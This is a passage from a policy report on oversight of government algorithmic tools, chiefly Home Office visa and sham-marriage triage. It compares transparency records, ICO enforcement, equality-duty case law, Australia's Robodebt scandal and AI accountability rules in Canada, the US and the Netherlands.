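- **Performance:** whichever measures the department considers most useful, along with any tests for bias.
- **Risk:** the impact assessments, the main risks and what the department is doing about each one.

Letting departments choose their own performance measures is reasonable, because a letter sorter and a fraud model need different ones, but it also lets departments choose measures that flatter their tools. For example, the owner of the hypothetical visa tool that sorted 10,000 applications could publish its accuracy of 82 per cent and omit that only 53 per cent of the files it marked complex were complex.

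Before a record goes online, a member of the central ATRS team checks that it is complete and understandable to a general reader. The guidance describes this check as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". Nobody outside the department has to confirm that the figures are right, which may be why the Foreign Office could publish two conflicting accuracy scores for what was probably the same classifier.

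According to the guidance, most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. In perhaps another hour, they could add the date and sample size behind each figure and name the unit that recalculated it. They should also update the record more often than they will probably want to. The guidance recommends a review every few months, and CARS might gain a dozen or more risk profiles in that time.

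### What the Information Commissioner can inspect and order

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has powers that auditors and the borders inspectorate lack. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 it can demand information from a department, inspect its premises and equipment, and watch staff handle data. It can then order the department to change or stop what it is doing, or fine it up to £17.5 million. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO summon people for interview and make an organisation commission a report from an expert the ICO approves.

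Such a report could be close to a compulsory independent check of a routing tool, but the ICO can only enforce data protection law. That law covers inaccurate data and unfair processing. It is much less useful against a daily target that gives officials too little time to read a file.

The ICO generally prefers to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them, because a fine takes money from public services. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a recent example. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office launched Helios, a system that tells border officers whom to stop for further checks. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors immediately. Helios had no proper channel for reporting errors, and the Home Office told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify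 the record that needed correcting. As a result, the ICO found, people were wrongly detained for additional checks.

In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. According to the ICO, a temporary reporting system began on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Staff were then making at least 40 reports a day on average, compared with about nine at the start. Errors may have become more common, but much of the increase probably came from giving staff a form that worked. An SRO who sees very few reported errors should check how easily staff can report them.

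The reprimand came nearly 26 months after the launch and did not order the Home Office to do anything. The ICO went further over a pilot in which the Home Office put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained in August 2022. In March 2024 the ICO issued an enforcement notice because the Home Office had not properly assessed how far the tags invaded people's privacy (ICO, 2024). Privacy International described such a notice as the strongest measure available to the ICO under data protection law, EIN reports. The ICO also warned the department that any future tagging on the same basis would be unlawful, but the pilot had already ended, so the people it tagged gained little from the warning.

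The ICO may not have the staff to act faster. In August, Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reported that the regulator had not received the resources it needed for "unprecedented" demand. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported a threat of legal action over how the ICO sorts complaints, a process critics called a "digital bin". Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says the regulator took "regulatory action" on only one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. That figure comes from a campaign group, and the ICO can resolve a complaint without formal action, but anyone who complains about a routing tool will probably have to wait.

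### Automated decisions since February 2026

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK's data protection rules prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by computer alone unless a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly agreed. The 2025 Act replaced that article with four new ones, which allow such decisions if the organisation has a lawful reason to use the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion.

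To judge whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An official who approves every recommendation in two seconds is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved. The ATRS guidance quotes the old Article 22, so departments should not rely on the guidance for the current law.

If the choice of queue affects the dental nurse significantly enough to meet the legal test, the Home Office should tell her and let her ask a person to reconsider. The department could offer this without waiting for a ruling. CARS marked about 50,000 visitor applications a month as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. If one in a hundred of those applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours a month.

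### Privacy International's complaint

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about two more Home Office tools, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). The EMRT concerns people whom the department monitors electronically. Computer Weekly described the 94-page complaint as a challenge to the use of algorithms in recommending whether to deport people.

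Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that migrants receive little clear information about how the tools use their data. It also alleges that the Home Office's assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate for IPIC, and that the department may never have done one for EMRT. According to the complaint, caseworkers get inconsistent guidance, and "design nudges" encourage them to accept a recommendation without much thought. For example, a screen could ask officials for reasons only when they disagree.

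The group argues that if officials rarely disagree with the tools' recommendations, the tools may in practice be making the decisions alone. The ICO could test this fairly easily by demanding the acceptance rate for each tool and the time each official spent on a case, then reading a sample of rejected and accepted recommendations. A high acceptance rate would not be enough to show that the tools were deciding alone, because the recommendations might be good.

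Privacy International had announced no outcome by May 2026, nine months after it complained to the ICO. If the ICO takes as long as it did over the GPS tags, it will decide in about March 2027. The group made its claim under the old Article 22, so a finding that officials were not meaningfully involved would also raise the question of whether the Home Office now provides the new safeguards.

### The equality duty and the Brown principles

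The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider groups, whereas data protection law mostly concerns individuals. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and those who don't. "Due regard" means the attention that the circumstances deserve, so a tool for visa applications needs more attention than one that sorts letters.

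When the Home Office carries out immigration functions, it is exempt from the duty to consider how to advance equality of opportunity in relation to age, religion, nationality or ethnic origin, but it must still consider whether a visa tool discriminates unlawfully on any of those grounds.

Judges assess compliance using six principles from *Brown*, a 2008 case about post office closures and an earlier duty towards disabled people:

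1. The people making a decision must know about the duty.
2. They must consider it before and during the decision, since a justification written afterwards is too late.
3. They must consider it in substance, with rigour and an open mind.
4. They cannot delegate it. Others may do the research, but the public body remains responsible.
5. The duty continues after the decision.
6. They should keep a record of what they considered.

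The fifth principle is the main legal reason to monitor a routing tool for fairness after launch. The Home Office created an obvious risk under the second and fifth principles when it extended an age rule from one application centre to the whole world without a new assessment. An equality impact assessment (EIA) that cites statistics for the wrong nationality is hard to reconcile with the third principle.

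The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether a department has complied with the duty and serve a notice requiring it to comply, which a court can enforce. Individuals and campaign groups can apply for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

### Why a supplier's word was not enough

The most important British judgment on the equality duty and algorithms is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. South Wales Police had used software from NEC to scan faces in public places and compare them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to its use near him in Cardiff in December 2017 and at a protest the following March. A lower court rejected all his claims, but the Court of Appeal agreed with him on three of five grounds, including the equality duty.

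The force had prepared an equality impact assessment before the trials, but it did not investigate whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. In court, it relied on three arguments that a senior responsible owner might also be tempted to use.

The first was an assurance from the supplier, NEC, whose witness said the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups. NEC would not disclose the details because they were commercially confidential. The judges faulted the police because they had "never sought to satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification". The duty belonged to the force, which could not pass it to a company whose claims it had no way of testing. The judges did not find that the software was biased or that NEC's account was wrong.

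The force also pointed out that an officer always looked at a match before anyone approached the person. The court accepted that this was a safeguard but not that it fulfilled the duty, because people also make mistakes identifying faces. The same reasoning weakens a department's argument that a routing tool needs little checking because an official makes the final decision.

Finally, a police officer had analysed the software's alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the software immediately deleted the data of everyone it did not match, so the officer couldn't know who had walked past the cameras. If it had wrongly flagged 60 of 48,000 white people scanned and 30 of 2,000 Black people, the alerts would show twice as many mistakes about white people, although each Black person was twelve times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A department that studies only re-routed files or upheld complaints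 could make the same error.

The ruling does not require a department to see a supplier's training data, which would often be impossible. The Foreign Office, for example, can't inspect everything OpenAI used to train GPT-4.1. But a department can test what the tool does with its own cases, and the SRO should insist on a contract that allows this and lets an outsider repeat the test. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later did this for a newer version of the NEC software. In its 2023 report, it found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police used, but more false matches for Black people at lower settings. The police could not have learned from a supplier's general assurance that changing one setting could make the software unfair.

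*Bridges* also has limits. The equality duty concerns how a public body reaches its decision, so a department that measures a gap, considers it seriously and keeps the tool may well have complied. Whether the gap itself is unlawful discrimination is a separate question. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not permanently ban the technology. Bridges himself knew about the cameras because the force had used marked vans and publicised the trials, whereas few visa applicants even know which queue they were in.

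### The sham-marriage tool

In Britain, registrars refer some couples to the Home Office if one partner's immigration status means the marriage could be a sham. A triage model rates each referral green or red. A red rating leads to an investigation, and the couple may have to wait 70 days to marry instead of 28. The model therefore closely fits the definition of a routing tool.

On 27 November 2020, Public Law Project, the charity that obtained DWP's fairness analysis, asked the Home Office whether the model used nationality and requested the EIA, any data protection assessments and the internal guidance. The Home Office replied within three weeks with two partly blacked-out documents. It withheld some officials' details and most of the criteria the model used, arguing that disclosing the criteria would harm the detection of crime. When the charity asked for the full analysis of the model's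 effect on different nationalities, the Home Office said it held nothing more than the review it had copied into the EIA.

The redacted EIA showed that the model failed between 20 and 25 per cent of couples in which one partner was Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian, compared with about 15 per cent for Pakistani nationals and 10 per cent for Indians. The Home Office said nationality was not one of the model's inputs.

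These figures do not show whether the model is unfair, because sham marriages may be more common in some groups. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the charity, pointed out that bias could also produce the gap, because the Home Office had trained the model on past investigations, which may have been more rigorous for some nationalities. To distinguish between these explanations, the Home Office could investigate a random sample of green couples and compare how often it finds shams in each group.

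### Does disclosure help people evade controls?

The Information Commissioner sided with the Home Office, and the charity appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which gave its judgment in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The Commissioner defended the Home Office's argument that organisers of sham marriages could use the criteria to coach couples. On this argument, even organisers who didn't know how much each criterion counted could combine the criteria with other public information to work out how to get a green rating.

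Joe Tomlinson, a law professor at York and another of the charity's witnesses, replied that the risk varies by criterion. The Home Office had already revealed three: the registrar's observations of the couple, the number of trips they had taken together and the difference in their ages. A couple can take an extra trip but can't change their ages. The charity also wasn't asking for the weights, so a couple who changed one answer could not know whether the change would help. The department had not claimed that revealing the three criteria did any damage.

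The tribunal dismissed the appeal on 1 February 2023. Its members had read the withheld criteria in private and concluded that, if these were published, people would probably adapt their behaviour or answers to match them. They also thought the Home Office was best placed to judge the harm. They accepted that there was some public interest in disclosure and that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but thought that publishing the criteria would do little to explain the discrimination because registrars' referrals could also be biased. The charity could challenge discrimination through judicial review.

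The First-tier Tribunal acknowledged that the Home Office probably held further information on the missing analysis, such as the figures behind the graph. But the charity had originally asked for "equality impact assessments", a term that did not cover the underlying data, so it would have to make a new request. Anyone seeking evidence about a routing tool should therefore ask explicitly for both the assessment and the spreadsheets, drafts and test results behind it.

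The tribunal was probably right that some of the criteria could help people cheat, and its members had seen the criteria, which the charity had not. Two other parts of its reasoning are weaker. It said the public interest was smaller because an investigation, not the triage, determined what happened to a couple. This repeats the "only routes" argument and overlooks the delay that a red rating causes. The tribunal also noted that individuals have a right to information about the logic of automated decisions. But that right covers decisions a computer makes alone, and the tribunal had relied on the process being "not solely automated". A couple could find that the Home Office treats the model as automated when refusing to disclose its criteria, then as human-led when they try to use that right.

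First-tier rulings do not bind later tribunals, so another panel could decide differently about another tool. In the meantime, the Home Office could publish the failure rate for each nationality, the number of couples behind each rate and the share of investigations that found a sham. These figures would not help anyone cheat, because they would not reveal how to get a green rating.

### How the routes compare

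The times below come from individual cases, and others may move faster or slower.

| Route | What it can reveal | Example of how long it takes | Can it compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATRS record | The owner, the purpose, and the performance figures the department chooses | CARS record published three years after launch | No |
| Freedom of information request | Documents the department already holds, minus exempt parts | Marriage tool: three weeks for a first reply, 26 months to the end of the appeal | Only the release of documents |
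| Complaint to the ICO | Almost any relevant record, though the public may see only a summary | GPS tags: 19 months | Yes, for breaches of data protection law |
| Judicial review | Evidence relevant to the claim, including witness statements | *Bridges*: 32 months from the first disputed use to the appeal ruling | Yes, if the department acted unlawfully |

Judicial review can work much faster than this if a department decides not to defend its tool. The Home Office dropped its earlier visa tool, the Streaming Tool, within months of the campaigners' challenge. But claimants normally have only three months from the decision to bring a case. They also risk paying the department's legal costs if they lose, so a charity can rarely afford to bring a case on suspicion alone.

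The cheaper routes therefore matter mainly because they supply evidence for the stronger ones. Privacy International based its complaint about IPIC and EMRT largely on documents that it and other groups had obtained through freedom of information requests. Public Law Project lost its appeal, but the Home Office released two more of the marriage tool's criteria during the case. A clear performance figure in an ATRS record gives a lawyer something specific to question, which may be one reason departments are cautious about including such figures.

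An individual applicant can also ask for her own data. If the dental nurse did so, the Home Office would normally have to reply within a month, free of charge, and might tell her that CARS had marked her file complex. It could withhold anything that would undermine immigration control, such as a risk profile she had matched. Even a full answer would cover only her own case. Finding out whether the rule about recent travel delays women who have just had a baby more than other applicants would require data on thousands of people, which an ordinary applicant has no right to see.

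## How four other countries separate owner and checker

British guidance encourages an independent check of a routing tool but does not require one. Canada and the United States require a review by someone who did not build the tool. Australia requires a named owner for each use of AI, and the Dutch national audit office has tested individual algorithms. Departments in these countries have not always followed the rules, and Australian officials misled an outside reviewer.

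### Australia: an owner for each use of AI

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* gives Australian agencies two roles to fill. An accountable official answers for how the whole agency carries out the government's AI policy. An accountable use case owner answers for one use of AI, such as a tool that sorts claims, and must:

- register it with the accountable official
- assess its impact
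- monitor and evaluate it regularly
- re-validate the assessment when necessary

The register lists each owner's name, the risk before and after safeguards, and the date of the latest assessment. For a high-risk use, it must also give the dates of the last review and the next one. Such a register could have helped the Home Office manage its visa risk profiles. When Neal's inspectors looked, 13 were overdue for review and another 13 had no review date.

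Agencies send their registers to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months and must notify it when they decide to deploy a high-risk use. But the notice is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case", so the DTA doesn't have to approve the tool. The standard also doesn't require anyone independent to check the owner's monitoring, so the person best placed to notice poor monitoring is the owner who arranged it.

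The owner's role is also looser than that of a British senior responsible owner (SRO). An agency can split it between business and technology staff, and owners can delegate their tasks. It is sensible for these staff to share the work, but they can more easily blame each other if they also share accountability.

The register also has no category for simple tools. Its four types of technology are generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. CARS, the Home Office's visa tool, fits none of them because it works from written rules. Australia's most notorious automated scheme would not fit either, because it used only arithmetic.

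### What officials told the Ombudsman about Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefit overpayments. It issued demands for money, so it was not a routing tool, but it is relevant here because the department went on using it for more than two years after an independent official investigated it in early 2017.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department would demand repayment unless the person showed that they had not under-reported their income.

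Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She correctly reported no income for the next 13 fortnights, but the scheme assumed she had earned A$1,000 in each of them. Unless she could prove otherwise, she would receive a bill for benefits she was entitled to.

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. That department was in effect the first outside checker, and it relied on what the Department of Human Services told it. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the scheme in March 2015.

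The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, opened an investigation on 10 January 2017. The office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) says it used its legal powers to ask Human Services for documents, including legal advice, and that the department withheld some of them.

Social Services was no more helpful to the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman's first request. The Ombudsman later received the advice, but with a misleading explanation. A royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that officials had claimed the design had changed since 2014 and the lawyers' objection no longer applied. The instructions given to the lawyers would have shown that this was false,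 and the royal commission found that officials including Wilson had deliberately withheld them.

Officials also had a chance to influence the wording of the Ombudsman's report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a former senior official at Human Services, readily admitted in evidence that he tried to influence the Ombudsman when the office asked for comments. One official had described the request to colleagues as "a great opportunity". The draft raised questions about whether the scheme was legal, but the final report left them out, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

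Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the royal commission that he chose not to comment on the scheme's legality because he could not reach a clear view. The commission thought he had at least seven reasons to doubt that the scheme was lawful, including that the department's legal advice had not convinced his own staff. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the commission's conclusion that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", because the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and protected it from critics. Human Services continued the scheme until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

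In 2026 the anti-corruption commission concluded that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct towards the Ombudsman and Withnell towards Social Services. It did not refer either to prosecutors, partly because their key admissions to its investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred.

### When a checker depends on the department's account

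The Ombudsman was independent and could demand documents. But that power is most useful to someone who already knows which documents exist, and it offers little protection against a false explanation of what they mean.

Officials find raw cases harder to explain away. A checker could have asked 100 people with Robodebt bills for their payslips and worked out what each had earned each fortnight. If 40 of them had owed nothing, what officials said about how the design had changed would no longer have mattered. That result would have given the Ombudsman a strong reason to seek outside legal advice on whether averaging was lawful, which the test itself could not have settled. The royal commission thought he should have seriously considered seeking such advice.

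A checker who can't resolve a question should publish the question. Glenn meant his silence on the legal question to be neutral, but people took it as approval. Even the anti-corruption commission's 2026 report says the Ombudsman had determined that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. A sentence saying that the legal position was unresolved would have been far less useful to the scheme's defenders than his silence.

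Letting a department comment on a draft is still reasonable, and Britain's National Audit Office does it to agree the facts. But the checker should record each change the department asks for and explain why it removed any finding.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. They included a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation, a further power to obtain information, and a log of the Ombudsman's communications with the department. The Commission also wanted in-house lawyers to oversee their departments' replies to the Ombudsman. This is a limited safeguard, because the Commission also found that pressure had influenced the lawyer who wrote the 2017 advice on Robodebt.

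The prime minister's department told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that the government had implemented all five recommendations. The commission relied partly on this assurance when it decided to make none of its own. Anyone can check whether Parliament has changed a law, so this assurance is safer to rely on than the ones the Ombudsman received, but it doesn't show that officials now behave differently.

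The royal commission also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. This body would be the independent checker that the DTA's standard lacks. The assurance of February 2026 did not mention this recommendation. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the inquiry considered the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal ineffective, as well as the Ombudsman.

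### Canada: peer review for tools above the lowest level

Canada's rules cover more kinds of software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to automated systems in general, so a tool with written rules like CARS would probably fall within it. The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone the department's head names instead, responsible for:

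1. completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes live
2. publishing the results
3. updating the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects. Each answer carries a weight, and the total score sets the system's impact level, from 1 (little) to 4 (very high). Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at level 2 or above must undergo peer review by outside experts. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed that departments finish the review before launch and publish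 a summary, and the directive has required both since 2023.

This arrangement lets the team that fills in the questionnaire influence whether anyone reviews its work. A team that describes a delay as a minor inconvenience may score few enough points to stay at level 1. Publishing the answers partly remedies this, because outsiders can see and dispute them.

They have done so with the Canadian immigration department's visa triage tool. The department rated the tool's effects as at most moderate and reversible, which suggests level 2 and therefore a compulsory peer review. But a peer reviewer who read only the department's documents could easily have missed the harm from waiting that Das and colleagues found in applicants' accounts.

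The published visa assessment shows that the department met its duty to publish, but not that anyone has checked the tool's live results. Peer review is poorly suited to checking those results because it takes place before launch. The department also identifies the reviewers and decides what to do with their advice, so it can still launch the system after a critical review. To extend the review to monitoring, the department could ask the same reviewers to return after a year, draw a sample of sorted applications and recalculate the waiting times.

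Canada's firmest limits on visa tools are two bans, which are simpler than any review. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), by a British lawyer who represents migrants, reports that the immigration department prohibits tools that automate refusals and tools whose results nobody can explain. An inspector could test compliance with either ban fairly quickly. Neither would help someone stuck in a slow queue, because a tool can delay an application for months without refusing it. Schwarzmann recommends both bans for Britain, along with an external audit that would require departments to correct faults before a tool goes live.

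### The United States: comply or switch it off

The American rules have the clearest penalty for failure. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required federal agencies to bring their "high-impact" AI up to a minimum standard by 3 April 2026 or safely stop using it.

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or their access to services such as housing and credit. It can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country and the detection of benefit fraud.

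The agency must test such a tool before launch, assess its impact, monitor it in use and give people a timely human review where appropriate. The memo also separates three roles. Developers build the tool, and someone in the agency who did not help develop it reviews the impact assessment and records any concerns. A third official reads those comments before signing to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give this third role to someone who answers for the tool's results, which makes this official the nearest American equivalent of an SRO.

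The reviewer is more independent of the tool than of the agency, because the reviewer and the official who accepts the risk could report to the same boss. The memo also doesn't require the reviewer to look at any individual cases, so a reviewer could meet its requirements by reading a well-written assessment, even if the tool is badly monitored.

An agency can also avoid some or all of the requirements in three ways:

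- **Reclassification:** an official explains in writing why a tool that the memo presumes to be high-impact is not.
- **Pilot:** the agency's chief AI officer certifies a trial of limited scale and duration.
- **Waiver:** the chief AI officer decides that meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid.

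Each of these exceptions has a good purpose. A department shouldn't have to complete a full assessment to try out a tool on 50 files. But the chief AI officer, who grants the exceptions, must also promote the agency's use of AI and so has a reason to keep tools running. British SROs have much the same conflict of interest over a single project.

The memo's definition excludes systems whose behaviour follows only rules written by people, so the American rules would not apply to CARS, however long its rules made someone wait. An agency could also argue that a machine-learning tool falls outside the definition because it is the principal basis for choosing a queue but not for the eventual visa decision. The memo covers "decisions or actions", so a queue that significantly affects people ought to count, but the agency makes that judgement first.

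### How American agencies met the deadline

The evidence so far suggests that the AI risk management deadline made agencies do some work they had put off and encouraged them to reclassify tools. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

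Other agencies were less thorough. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring plans unfinished. The Departments of Justice, Health and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update.

The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, as not high-impact. That may well be correct, since drafting an email rarely affects anybody's rights. The department had also waived the independent review of a document search tool at its Los Alamos laboratory. The inventory described this tool as not high-impact, so it's unclear why it needed a waiver.

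Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, published its updated AI inventory in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The border agency had downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the department said the tool had become operational in September 2025. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before the inventory listed it as in use.

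ICE had also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The new rules may have prompted this, but Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

Nobody outside these agencies could have spotted the changes without the public inventories. A weakness of the inventories is that each agency writes its own entries. In 2024, GAO, Congress's audit office, examined whether Homeland Security had verified its inventory of AI for cybersecurity. An outside auditor could usefully do the same for the department's immigration tools, starting with every entry the department had downgraded or moved back to a pilot.

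The definition of high-impact AI may be getting narrower in practice. The 2025 memo lists pre-employment screening for federal jobs among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The word "supports" has much the same effect as "only routes" has in Britain. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads the top 20, the manager makes the final choice but never considers the other 480.

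### The Netherlands: auditors who test the algorithm

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has examined individual algorithms instead of relying only on departments' descriptions. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out its method, a list of questions based on existing laws and standards that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The auditors tried the method on three algorithms and could analyse all of them, so none was a "black box". They also recommended continuous monitoring.

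The following year the auditors applied the method more widely. *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. The failures exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over an algorithm's performance. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the results are comparable because the auditors used the same questions for each. They also published their framework, so a department can work through it before an audit.

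The Netherlands Court of Audit cannot switch off an algorithm that fails. After its 2022 audit, the State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the audited organisations on their shortcomings and to tell parliament about follow-up measures (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The organisations remained responsible for their own algorithms. The promise is a good start, but only a repeat test would show whether the six algorithms that failed now meet the basic requirements.

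Two years later, a broader survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), found that many organisations still did not know enough about their own systems. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these, they had not weighed the risks against the benefits. Only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, appeared in the public register. Excluding the 167 systems that were still experimental would raise that share to about 8 per cent at most.

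The auditors also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. American agencies and Canadian project teams have a similar incentive, because a higher rating brings more work. To counter this, the auditor could re-rate 20 randomly chosen low-rated systems each year without seeing the original assessment.

The 2022 audit did not prevent failures elsewhere. In February 2026 the probation service turned out to have used faulty algorithms to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). An auditor who tests nine algorithms can show other departments what a proper check involves, but most will still have to arrange their own.

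### The five countries compared

Courts can intervene in all five countries, so the last column covers only what can happen without a lawsuit.

| Country | Named owner | Mandatory independent review | Checker's access to raw data | Power to stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Accountable use case owner, though agencies can split the role | None in the accountability standard | The Ombudsman can demand documents but has to know what to ask for | The agency; notifying the DTA does not block a tool |
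| Canada | Assistant deputy minister or a named substitute | Peer review before launch, from level 2 upwards | Depends largely on what the department provides | The department; peer reviewers advise |
| United States | The official who signs to accept the risk | Yes for high-impact AI, by someone in the same agency | The memo doesn't specify any for the reviewer | The agency, which must stop a high-impact tool that breaks the rules |
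| Netherlands | The organisation that uses the algorithm | No general rule; the Court of Audit chooses what to test | Auditors analyse the algorithm itself | The organisation; the Court of Audit can only report |
| United Kingdom | Senior responsible owner | None; guidance recommends it "where appropriate" | Wide for auditors and inspectors, if they choose to look | The SRO, if the appointment includes that power; the ICO for breaches of data protection law |

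Britain has the strongest arrangements for ownership, since the other countries are more willing to divide the owner's role or assign it to an organisation. Its arrangements for review are weaker than those of Canada and the United States. But neither of those countries' reviews would be enough for a visa tool, because both focus mainly on the assessment rather than the figures the department produces afterwards.

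The American deadline is the easiest rule for Britain to adopt. The Home Office could make each CARS risk profile expire on its review date unless someone had reviewed it and its equality impact assessment. The 13 overdue profiles would then have lapsed before Neal's inspectors arrived, and the 13 without a review date would have needed one. Some of the lapsed profiles may have been helping staff catch forged documents, so the department would need a way to extend a useful profile for a month or two. Someone other than the SRO should approve each extension, and the Home Office should publish how many it grants.
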